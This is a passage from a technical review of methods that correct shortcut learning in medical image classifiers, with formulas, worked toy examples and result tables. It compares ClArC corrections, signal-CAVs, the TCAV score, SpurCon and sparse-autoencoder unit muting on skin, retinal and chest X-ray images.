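One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which compares the distances between images measured in $z_1$ with those measured in $z_2$ and is zero only if the two are independent. Another is an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing one pair of numbers reduces uncertainty about the other. This estimate requires training an additional network. Müller and Berens also tried an adversarial method, in which a second classifier learns to detect the unwanted feature while the main network learns activations that make it fail. To rebalance the data, they repeated images from the rare groups until the groups were equally common.

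The benchmark included chest X-rays and retinal scans. For the X-rays, the disease was pleural effusion and the unwanted feature was the patient's sex. Some of the retinal scans showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The researchers added an artifact to the retinal scans by weakening all patterns of a certain fineness across the whole image, so nobody could have marked it with an outline. In both training sets, 95% of the images fit the spurious correlation. The table gives the AUC on a balanced test set, where the correlation was absent, and on an inverted one, where 95% of the images came from the combinations that were rare in training.

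| Method | Chest X-rays, balanced | Chest X-rays, inverted | Retinal scans, balanced | Retinal scans, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial method | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

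Rebalancing combined with distance correlation gave the best results overall, but its advantage over rebalancing alone comes from the retinal scans. On the inverted chest X-rays, the two differed by 0.01, much less than the variation between training runs, and distance correlation alone barely helped. When 95% of the images fit the pattern, the disease and the artifact nearly always occur together, which makes it hard to learn one set of numbers that predicts the disease and an independent set that predicts the artifact.

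The networks' activations differ in a way that the AUC does not show. Using only the two numbers meant to represent the disease, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex in 85% of cases for the uncorrected network, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combined method, compared with 50% by guessing. A network that still encodes sex may not use it for the diagnosis, but the information remains available to later layers.

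Mutual information did about as well as the combined method but was much slower to train, taking 52 minutes on the chest X-rays compared with 3. The benefits depended on the strength of the correlation. On the retinal scans, they became clear only when about 90% of the training images fit the pattern, while on the chest X-rays several methods helped at 70 to 85%.

Müller and Berens trained every network from random weights and needed an artifact label for every training image. Their results are useful for building a new classifier but do not show that the approach could repair one that is already trained.

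*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large pretrained network fixed, trains a small network on its activations and fits a simple classifier to the small network's output. An expert labels 10 images from each group, and each remaining image gets the artifact label of the examples it most resembles. The small network then learns to give similar activations to images with the same diagnosis. Training encourages this similarity most strongly between two images of the same patient that differ only in the artifact, such as X-rays of a collapsed lung before and after a doctor inserts a tube.

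SpurCon was tested on chest X-rays where a classifier could use medical devices as a cue for a collapsed lung, a problem Zech and colleagues had warned about but not measured. In about 98% of the training X-rays, either the lung was collapsed and a device was present, or the finding was normal and no device was present. A simple classifier on the fixed activations had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Giving more weight to images from rare groups raised this to 71.0%, and SpurCon reached 73.0%, so most of the improvement came from the weighting. On skin images with rulers, the three accuracies were 0%, 58.6% and 65.0%, though one of the four groups in that test had only 27 images.

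DFR did worse in the same comparison, with 58.6% on the X-rays and 26.9% on the skin images. Like DFR, the simple weighted classifier refits a last layer to fixed activations so that rare groups count more. A likely reason for the gap is that the weighted classifier's activations came from a network pretrained on medical images and text, while DFR used a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on the biased data. The two methods also used different estimates of the artifact labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but the result fits the assumption that DFR can only reweight features the network already has.

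Wrong labels weaken the correction. When Nadir and colleagues deliberately changed 20% of the estimated artifact labels for the skin images, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.7%, lower than the simple weighted classifier's accuracy with its original labels.

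## Describing a bias as a direction in latent space

The ClArC corrections describe an artifact by its concept activation vector (CAV), the direction in which an image's activations move when someone adds the artifact to the image. The corrections depend heavily on the CAV pointing the right way, but the usual method of computing one often gets the direction wrong.

### Which images to compare

A developer first chooses an inner layer, which divides the network into two parts. The first part turns an image $x$ into activations $a(x)$, and the second, the head $\tilde f$, turns them into an output. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces an activation at every position in the image. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, kept only each filter's highest activation, which leaves one number per filter regardless of where the artifact lies.

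The developer then collects activations for images with and without the artifact and computes a direction from the activations without it to those with it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to explain networks, and compared images of a concept with random images. Dreyer and colleagues, who wanted to correct networks, took both sets of images from the one class that contained the artifact in the training data.

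In the toy classifier for skin lesions, the direction depends on which images the developer compares. Activation $a_1$ represents the evidence of melanoma, and $a_2$ represents the presence of a patch. Suppose there are 100 benign lesions with an average $a_1$ of −1 and 100 melanomas with an average of 1. Half of the benign lesions have a patch and none of the melanomas do. The patched images then average (−1, 1). The other 150 images are mostly melanomas and average (0.33, 0), so the difference is (−1.33, 1). This direction changes the melanoma activation more than the patch activation. If the developer compares only benign lesions with and without patches, the difference is (0, 1), which is exactly the effect of a patch.

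The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The CAV from all 200 images has a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with the effect of a patch.

Computing the CAV from images with a single diagnosis removes the differences between diagnoses but no others. If doctors lay rulers mainly beside large moles, benign lesions with and without rulers will still differ in size, and the CAV will partly represent size.

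### Classifier weights and signal-CAVs

Let $q_i$ be the artifact label of image $i$, 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is absent. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and use its weights as the CAV. With ridge regression, one of several suitable classifiers, the weights are

$$h^{\text{classifier}} = \arg\min_{w}\; \min_{b}\; \sum_i \big(q_i - w^{\top}a(x_i) - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

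where $b$ is a constant and $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the widest gap between the two sets, are a more common choice.

A signal-CAV needs no classifier. Its formula is

$$h^{\text{signal}} = \sum_i \big(a(x_i) - \bar a\big)\big(q_i - \bar q\big),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation and $\bar q$ the average label. With yes-or-no labels, the sum simplifies to a multiple of the difference between the two sets' averages, so the signal-CAV points straight from the centre of the images without the artifact to the centre of those with it.

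A linear classifier predicts the label from the activations, while a signal-CAV describes how the activations change with the label. Their directions can differ because a classifier also uses activations unrelated to the artifact if they help cancel noise.

Suppose a layer has two activations, $(q + n,\; n)$, where $q$ is 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is noise that varies from image to image, such as the darkness of the patient's skin. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives $q$ exactly, so the best classifier weights are (1, −1). But adding the artifact to an image raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the artifact's true direction is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the weights and this direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The signal-CAV is close to (1, 0), because the noise has about the same average in images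 with and without the artifact.

The error is smaller if each activation also has noise of its own, which subtraction cannot cancel. If this noise is as strong as the shared noise, the best weights are (1, −0.5) and the similarity rises to 0.89. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for logistic regression and SVMs.

Pahde and colleagues also show that the scale of the activations matters. Suppose an artifact raises two activations by 1 each and a logistic regression gives them equal weights. If the first activation were measured in units a tenth as large, the artifact would move the activations along (10, 1). The regression would compensate with a smaller weight on the first activation, giving weights proportional to (0.1, 1), and the cosine similarity between the weights and the artifact's direction would fall from 1 to 0.20.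 A signal-CAV would still point along the artifact's direction. Rescaling all activations to a common range helps the regression, but Pahde and colleagues report that people often skip this step, and that signal-CAVs were more accurate even with rescaling.

Classifier weights are better for finding images that contain the artifact. In the example with shared noise, the weights separate the two sets perfectly. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, ranking images along the true direction (1, 0) gives an AUC of only 0.76. A developer could therefore reasonably use one CAV to label images and another to correct the network.

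Signal-CAVs also need enough images for the noise to average out. With ten images in each set, the average noise would typically differ between the sets by about 0.45, nearly half the size of the artifact's effect.

### Testing the direction

Dreyer and colleagues tested CAVs by inserting artifacts into images and measuring how the activations changed. If $\tilde x_i$ is image $i$ with the artifact added, the change is $\Delta a_i = a(\tilde x_i) - a(x_i)$, and the overall alignment of a CAV $h$ is its cosine similarity with the average change,

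$$\bar s = \cos\Big(h,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta a_i\Big).$$

Two tests used artifacts that cover whole medical images. One brightened hand X-rays from a data set for estimating children's bone age by moving every pixel 30% of the way towards white. The other hid a text message in the last few bits of the pixel values in skin images. For VGG-16, the network discussed here, the message changed each value by at most 7 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hardly visible. A third test used timestamps on everyday photographs.

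On VGG-16, overall alignment was above 90% for signal-CAVs and below 60% for CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression. Results were similar on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. Heatmaps of the CAVs would not have revealed this difference, because every type of CAV seemed to highlight the artifact about equally well in all three controlled tests.

These tests favour signal-CAVs to some extent. When researchers insert an artifact into randomly chosen images of one class, the images with and without it differ, on average, only in the artifact. A signal-CAV measures the difference between their average activations, which therefore estimates the change that the test uses as the correct answer. Real artifacts are not distributed at random, as the rulers beside large moles show, so 90% is probably optimistic for them. The low scores of the other CAVs are harder to excuse because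 they had the same favourable data.

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at every convolutional layer of VGG-16, using the brightened X-rays and skin images with timestamps on 1% of the melanomas. Signal-CAVs were better aligned at every layer, and SVMs separated the images better, as expected from the two formulas. For the timestamps, the neurons with the largest entries in the signal-CAV responded to timestamps, while some of the neurons with the largest SVM weights responded to other things.

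### What a better direction does for a correction

Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks with RR-ClArC, which penalises a network's sensitivity along a CAV, and varied only how they computed the CAV. The table gives percent accuracy on test images that all contained the artifact. The band-aids occur naturally in the skin images, and the other two artifacts were inserted.

| Network | Artifact | Uncorrected | CAV from an SVM | Signal-CAV |
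|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Brightness, hand X-rays | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| VGG-16 | Timestamp, skin images | 28 | 36 | 69 |
| VGG-16 | Band-aid, skin images | 75 | 78 | 79 |
| ResNet-18 | Brightness, hand X-rays | 48 | 73 | 67 |
| ResNet-18 | Timestamp, skin images | 54 | 59 | 73 |
| ResNet-18 | Band-aid, skin images | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness, hand X-rays | 46 | 50 | 61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp, skin images | 55 | 54 | 61 |
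| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid, skin images | 82 | 82 | 79 |

The signal-CAV made the largest difference for timestamps on VGG-16, where using the SVM's direction left most of the problem uncorrected. The signal-CAV did worse than the SVM for brightness on ResNet-18. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the artifact's direction in that case.

A better-aligned CAV did not always preserve accuracy on clean images. For timestamps on ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with the signal-CAV and to 82% with the SVM. For brightness on VGG-16, it stayed at 78% with the signal-CAV but fell to 69% with the SVM.

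The evidence for signal-CAVs is strong for inserted artifacts but weaker for the real ones that developers have to correct. Correction helped much less with band-aids, partly because they had only a small effect on the uncorrected networks and partly because the test was crude. To make biased test images, the researchers used automatically computed masks to cut band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them onto others. Heatmaps showed a clearer benefit on VGG-16, where the share of relevance on the band-aid fell from 51% to 46% with the SVM and to 31% with the signal-CAV. On the same network, the signal-CAV raised accuracy on biased images from 72% to 79% for rulers and left it at 75% for skin markings.

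### Measuring sensitivity with the TCAV score

A CAV can also measure whether a network responds to an artifact. The network's sensitivity for an image is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the CAV, $\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h$. Kim and colleagues turned this into a score called TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". For a set of images $X$, it is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X : \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h > 0\}\big|}{|X|},$$

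the share of images whose output rises along the CAV. A score near 1 means that the artifact almost always raises the output, a score near 0 means that it almost always lowers it, and about 0.5 is usually read as no consistent influence. In Kim and colleagues' work, $X$ contains the images of one class. Dreyer and colleagues use the images that contain the artifact.

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if the images in each set have nothing meaningful in common. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues compute the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random comparison images. They accept a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

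They applied the score to a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For mild cases, a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more advanced stage had a relatively high score. This matched the network's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate. An expert who saw the results said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less importance in mild cases.

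The TCAV score's main weakness is that it depends only on the sign of the sensitivity for each image, not on its size. The toy classifier's output is $a_1 - 2a_2$, so its sensitivity along the patch direction (0, 1) is −2 for every image and its TCAV score is 0. If a correction shrank the weight from −2 to −0.001, the shortcut would be practically gone, but the score would still be 0. The score can also hide a strong effect. If an artifact strongly raised the output for half of the images and strongly lowered it for the rest, the score would be 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that the artifact had little influence.

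This happens in real networks. On the skin images with hidden messages, Dreyer and colleagues' uncorrected ResNet-18 had a TCAV score of 1.00. Correcting it with A-ClArC reduced the average size of the sensitivity by 78%, but the score only fell to 0.98. RR-ClArC reduced the average size by 99%, and the score was still 0.76. It is better to report the average absolute sensitivity,

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \big|\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big| ,$$

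alongside the score. This number depends on the scale of the activations and the length of the CAV, so it is useful for comparing a network before and after a correction but not for comparing different networks.

Neither measure is reliable if the CAV points in the wrong direction. In the example with activations $(q + n,\; n)$, a network that outputs only the second activation is unaffected by the artifact. But its sensitivity along the classifier weights (1, −1) is −1 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 and the artifact appears to have a strong influence. A network that adds the two activations responds to the artifact, but its sensitivity along (1, −1) is zero, so a penalty on that sensitivity would not correct it.

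Pahde and colleagues tested this with synthetic bird images in which each class differed from the others by a single body part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. A network had to use that part to identify the class, so the TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. With signal-CAVs, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks. CAVs from classifiers matched this on ResNet-18 but understated the body part's influence on VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0.

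### Whether the artifact has a single direction

Both formulas assume that the artifact moves activations in roughly the same direction in every image. Suppose a white timestamp on a dark image raises an activation by 1, and a black timestamp on a light image lowers it by 1. If the two are equally common, the average change is zero, so the signal-CAV misses the effect. The network could still detect timestamps from how far the activation is from its usual value.

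Dreyer and colleagues found that CAVs generally agreed less well with the change in a single image than with the average change over all images. In some cases, this was because the artifact had little effect, as when they brightened an X-ray that was already bright.

*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) proposes describing a concept by a region of latent space instead of a direction. This only requires that images with similar activations tend to either all contain the concept or all lack it, so it could handle both colours of timestamp. But a region does not give the single fixed direction that the ClArC corrections need. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) reports that a straight boundary can separate concepts in most cases, but that concept vectors had less influence on the output when the boundary was more complex. A single direction therefore seems a reasonable approximation for many artifacts,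 though a developer should check it for each one.

### Whether the direction is separate from the disease

A CAV for an artifact may also represent another concept, a problem known as entanglement. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that the TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of the other without the user knowing. When such a CAV is used for correction, suppressing the artifact may also suppress signs of the disease. Dreyer and colleagues give this as a reason to expect some loss of accuracy on clean images.

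Entanglement can come from the data or from the network. In the example of rulers beside large moles, the data cause it, and a developer could fix it by comparing moles of the same size. But if the network uses some of the same activations for rulers and for the edges of a lesion, the two directions overlap, and better-matched images cannot separate them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that both classifier CAVs and signal-CAVs are computed for one concept at a time, so neither accounts for other concepts that occur with it.

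Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) test this problem most directly in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a VGG-16 network on skin images, then measured how important various concepts were to it, using separate images in which some of the melanomas had a circular microscope border. The network had never seen this border in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. The border still scored as considerably important with both types of CAV.

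A second test used a network that had learned the microscope border as a shortcut but had never seen a timestamp. The researchers added timestamps mostly to images with the border, so that the two were correlated. The measured importance of the timestamp was about 9% with signal-CAVs and between 0.5% and 11% with classifier CAVs. If importance were divided equally among the 18 concepts and diagnoses compared, each would get 5.6%, so with signal-CAVs, an artifact the network had never learned appeared more important than average.

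Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, gave the unlearned artifacts less than 1% in both tests. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each labelled concept and the diagnosis explain, considering them all together. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes that variation to the one with the stronger link to the activations. This prevents many false alarms but could also hide a real shortcut that is closely correlated with something stronger. The researchers have not yet tested whether ICON's directions lead to better corrections.

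These results call for caution in diagnosing a bias more than in correcting it, because a signal-CAV can accurately describe how an artifact changes the network's activations even if that change does not affect its output. Before correcting a bias, a developer should check that adding the artifact to an image changes the output.

### Choosing the layer

An artifact can be easy to isolate in one layer and impossible to isolate in another. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise colours from the activations of any layer but recognised objects and people better in later layers. This fits the retrieval results for brightness and pacemakers in chest X-rays.

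A layer can also be too late for a CAV, which, like DFR, cannot separate patches from signs of melanoma when the layer contains only the toy classifier's score. An early layer may contain an artifact simply because it is in the image, even if the network does not use it. Rane and colleagues found the microscope border in the early layers of both a network that used it and one that did not. In the latter, the border had largely disappeared by four layers before the output.

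Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of each network and call the best choice of layer an open question. Comparing TCAV scores between layers can't identify the best one because, as Rane and colleagues note, existing concept scores are not comparable across layers. A developer who can insert the artifact, such as a brightness shift or a pasted patch, can measure the alignment at each layer and try the correction at the most promising ones. For an artifact known only from hospital records, the developer has to choose the layer by the corrected network's accuracy on validation images.

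## Correcting by changing the activations

Once a developer has a CAV for an artifact, the most direct correction is to change the activations before they reach the head, the part of the network that follows the chosen layer and produces the diagnosis. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) proposed two ways to do this. P-ClArC removes the artifact from the activations, while A-ClArC adds it to every image's activations and retrains the head.

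### Moving the activations along the CAV

Let $a$ be an image's activations at the chosen layer and $v$ the CAV, scaled to length 1. The number $v^{\top}a$ is the image's component along the CAV. Both corrections replace it with the component of a reference point $z$:

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z).$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same.

For P-ClArC, $z$ is the average activation of clean images. The developer inserts the formula into the network as an extra step after the chosen layer, and it stays there for every new patient. No weights change, so in principle the method needs no fine-tuning. If the head is a single linear layer with the score $w^{\top}a + b$, the extra step has the same effect as new weights and a new constant,

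$$w' = w - (w^{\top}v)\,v, \qquad b' = b + (w^{\top}v)(v^{\top}z).$$

The new weights are perpendicular to the CAV, so moving an image along the CAV no longer affects its score.

For A-ClArC, $z$ is the average activation of images with the artifact. The developer applies the formula and continues training on the usual diagnoses. Images of every diagnosis now have about the same component along the CAV, so this component no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. The developer trains only the layers after the chosen one and keeps the earlier layers frozen. If the earlier layers changed, they could represent the artifact in a different direction, and the CAV would no longer match it.

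Anders and colleagues make clear that P-ClArC's step stays in place when the network is in use, but are less clear about whether A-ClArC's does. They describe adding the artifact during fine-tuning, but their pseudocode returns a network that still contains the step. They also tested a weaker version that changed the activations with 50% probability and mixed the original activations and the CAV in equal parts.

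### The two-number classifier after each correction

The toy classifier for skin lesions computes the score $a_1 - 2a_2$, where $a_1$ is the evidence of melanoma and $a_2$ is 1 if a patch lies beside the lesion. A perfect CAV for the patch is (0, 1), and clean images have $a_2 = 0$. P-ClArC therefore sets $a_2$ to 0 for every image, which leaves the score $a_1$. The classifier had missed the melanoma with $a_1 = 1.5$ and a patch, giving it a score of −0.5. After the correction, its score is 1.5.

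The correction also removes the right answers that depended on the patch. The slightly suspicious benign lesion with $a_1 = 0.5$ and a patch used to score −1.5, but now scores 0.5, which is a false alarm. P-ClArC cannot improve the network's classification of such lesions, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anders and colleagues therefore recommend it for estimating how well a network would perform without the artifact.

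A-ClArC sets $a_2$ to 1 for every image. Suppose the head can also learn an offset $b$, which starts at 0, so that its score is

$$w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + b = w_1 a_1 + (w_2 + b).$$

During fine-tuning, the loss depends only on $w_2 + b$, so the patch's weight $w_2$ and the offset $b$ have the same gradient and change by the same amount at each step. If $w_1$ stays at 1 and training stops once the patch and the offset cancel, $w_2$ will have risen from −2 to −1 and $b$ from 0 to 1.

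If the extra step stays in the network, every new image also gets $a_2 = 1$, the score is $a_1$, and the correction is complete. If the developer removes the step, the score is $a_1 - a_2 + 1$. The melanoma with the patch then scores 1.5 and is no longer missed. Without the patch it would score 2.5, so the patch still lowers the score by 1, and the network has unlearned only half of the bias. A harmless lesion with $a_1 = -0.5$ and no patch scores 0.5, a false alarm that the uncorrected classifier did not raise.

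This is an illustration, not a prediction for real networks. It assumes the weight and the offset learn at the same rate and nothing else in the head changes. It also doesn't apply to the random version that Anders and colleagues tested, in which $a_2$ differs between images and an offset alone cannot make up for the weight. But it shows that a head can adapt to a constant artifact without becoming insensitive to it.

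### The cost of a misaligned CAV

So far the CAV has matched the patch's true direction exactly. Now suppose that its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.8, and that clean images average zero on both activations, so P-ClArC adds no constant. Two such CAVs are possible in two dimensions, with very different effects.

| CAV | Weights after P-ClArC | Melanoma with patch, $a_1 = 1.5$ | Melanoma without patch, $a_1 = 1.5$ | Harmless lesion without patch, $a_1 = -1$ |
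|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), correct | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, −1.2) | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.32, −0.24) | −0.72 | −0.48 | 0.32 |

With (0.6, 0.8), the correction is incomplete but useful. The classifier still misses melanomas with a patch if $a_1$ is below 0.75, but before the correction it missed those with $a_1$ below 2. With (−0.6, 0.8), the weight of $a_1$ becomes negative, so stronger evidence of melanoma makes the classifier less likely to predict it. The classifier misses the two melanomas and calls the harmless lesion malignant. For CAVs that tilt in this direction, the weight becomes negative once the cosine similarity falls below about 0.89.

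A carelessly computed CAV would tilt in this direction. The CAV computed earlier from all 200 training images, benign and malignant together, is (−0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Projecting it out gives the weights (−0.6, −0.8), which also reverse the diagnosis.

A real layer has hundreds of activations, and much of a CAV's error may lie in directions that hardly affect the diagnosis. Still, CAVs for real artifacts can be far from accurate. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared signal-CAVs for three skin image artifacts with the changes in activations caused by pasting the artifact into clean images. On VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 for light reflections, 0.48 for band-aids and 0.44 for ink. On EfficientNet-B0, it was about zero for band-aids and ink, no better than a random direction. The researchers compared the CAV with the change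 in each image, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the average change. When they computed the CAVs from pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact, the EfficientNet-B0 averages rose to 0.45 for band-aids and 0.44 for ink.

### Harm to valid features

Even a CAV that exactly matches the artifact's effect can do harm if signs of disease lie partly along the same direction. P-ClArC assumes that clean images all have nearly the same component along the CAV, so that setting this component to their average changes them little.

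Anders and colleagues' own test on skin images seemed to support this. They used a VGG-16 network and a public collection in which coloured band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi (harmless moles). Adding the band-aid CAV to the activations of every training image at a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11. With P-ClArC, it returned to about 0.96.

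Most of this recovery follows from the formula. For any number $c$, $h(a + cv) = h(a)$, so P-ClArC cancels any shift along its own CAV, whether or not the CAV represents band-aids. When the researchers applied P-ClArC directly to the pixels, where they judged the CAV to be meaningless, it still raised the probability from 0.38 to 0.83. The result does show that P-ClArC barely affected the network's outputs on ordinary training images, since their corrected activations are the same with or without the added CAV. The heatmaps are better evidence that it acted on the band-aids, because in three example images relevance moved from the band-aid to the mole.

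A test on photographs of faces was less encouraging. The researchers trained a network to classify faces as male or female and computed a CAV for shirt collars from pictures of men, because few of the women wore one. The correction reduced the relevance of collars in pictures of men, but not reliably in pictures of women. It also suppressed uncovered ears, which often appeared with collars, and overall accuracy fell. The same difficulty could arise with skin lesions if a developer has patches only beside benign lesions and must compute the CAV from those, because the correction matters most for melanomas.

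Bareeva and colleagues tested the assumption about clean images and found it did not hold. Clean skin images varied considerably along the CAV for light reflections, and those with pale skin or white patches had especially high values. These features may matter for the diagnosis, and P-ClArC would suppress them together with the reflections. The CAVs for all three artifacts also overlapped with the average directions of some diagnoses.

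When the researchers used P-ClArC to remove all three artifacts at once, accuracy on clean test images fell from 83.3% to 61.0% on ResNet-18, from 79.5% to 63.8% on VGG-16 and from 85.3% to 51.5% on EfficientNet-B0. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0 to 8.5. About half of the images in this collection show melanocytic nevi, the most common of the eight diagnoses, so a classifier that gave every image that diagnosis would be about as accurate as the corrected EfficientNet-B0. It would also have about the same F1 score, if F1 is averaged over the diagnoses.

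These results are more informative than the 0.96 from Anders and colleagues, which was measured on training images after removing a single artifact. Removing more directions can also do more damage. On computer-generated pictures of birds, removing ten background objects with P-ClArC reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%.

### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy is to leave most images alone. Their method, Reactive ClArC or R-ClArC, first runs the network normally and checks a condition that the developer has chosen. If the condition holds, it applies P-ClArC and runs the head again:

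$$h_r(a) = \begin{cases} h(a) & \text{if the condition holds,} \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers tested two conditions for applying the correction. The class condition holds if the network predicts a diagnosis that the artifact is known to bias it towards, such as melanocytic nevus for band-aids. The artifact condition holds if a separate linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations. They also tried requiring both conditions, and suggest that a doctor could trigger the correction after looking at a heatmap. When there are several artifacts, the method removes only those whose condition holds.

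In the toy example with the harmful CAV (−0.6, 0.8), the class condition would apply the correction only when the classifier predicts "benign". The melanoma without a patch would keep its score of 1.5, but the harmless lesion with $a_1 = -1$ would still become a false alarm. The artifact condition would leave both images uncorrected. Neither condition would help the melanoma with the patch, because its corrected score is −0.72. A condition limits how many images a bad CAV can harm without improving the CAV itself.

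The table gives percent accuracy on clean skin images and on test images into which the researchers had pasted a light reflection.

| Correction | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, reflection | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| P-ClArC | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
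| R-ClArC, class condition | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| R-ClArC, artifact condition | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

R-ClArC avoided most of the harm to clean images, but it helped less on images with a reflection, and how much it helped depended on the condition used. The class condition worked best on two networks, but on VGG-16, P-ClArC, which corrects every image, did better.

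The artifact detector seems to have missed most of the pasted reflections, although it had scored 93.4% on held-out images from the original collection. Every image in the second test contained a reflection, so a perfect detector would have triggered the correction each time. On VGG-16, however, accuracy rose only from 20.1% to 27.6%, far below the 56.8% reached with P-ClArC.

On test images with naturally occurring artifacts, R-ClArC made little difference to ResNet-18's accuracy and raised VGG-16's by up to about five percentage points. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to about 60%, whichever condition triggered the correction. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 56 images. Part of the drop may also come from losing answers that were right for the wrong reason, since these artifacts mostly appear with the diagnoses they push the model towards. But it could equally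 come from damage to the model's information about signs of disease, which R-ClArC does not prevent once the correction is triggered.

### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

The harm to valid features comes from removing a whole direction that the artifact shares with other features. A sparse autoencoder may be able to separate these features first. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many units, most of which are close to zero for any given image, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. If $h_{ij}$ is the value of unit $j$ for image $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the reconstruction of the activations $a_i$, its training loss is

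$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert a_i - \hat a_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j} |h_{ij}|.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the units' values small, which encourages each unit to represent one specific feature.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a classifier's last inner layer. They then calculated the correlation between each autoencoder unit and the artifact label across a set of labeled images. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructed the activations and passed them to the classifier's unchanged last layer.

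Muting a unit changes the reconstruction only for images in which the unit was active. If a unit responds only to patches, muting it doesn't change the reconstruction of clean images, so there is no need for the separate detector that R-ClArC requires. But the reconstruction replaces the original activations for every image, so reconstruction errors can still affect clean images.

The researchers tested muting on skin images in which half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones had a coloured bandage. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which here is accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage. Besides DFR, it includes group subsampling, which retrains on equal numbers of images from each group.

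| Network and method | 25 labels per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, uncorrected | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| ResNet50, DFR | 20.6 | 30.3 | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| ResNet50, group subsampling | 27.7 | 38.4 | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| ResNet50, muting | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| AlexNet, uncorrected | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| AlexNet, DFR | 47.0 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 66.1 |
| AlexNet, group subsampling | 45.2 | 53.1 | 59.7 | 66.5 |
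| AlexNet, muting | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.5 | 58.9 |

Muting has a clear advantage when labels are scarce. With 25 labels per group on ResNet50, it more than doubled worst-group accuracy, while DFR lowered it. Muting also raised average-group accuracy from 71.6% to 83.0%, so the worst group's gain was not offset by losses in the other groups. On AlexNet, DFR and group subsampling overtook muting at 100 labels per group. This makes sense if ResNet50 represents bandages in a few easily found units, while AlexNet mixes them with other features in a way that more labels cannot undo.

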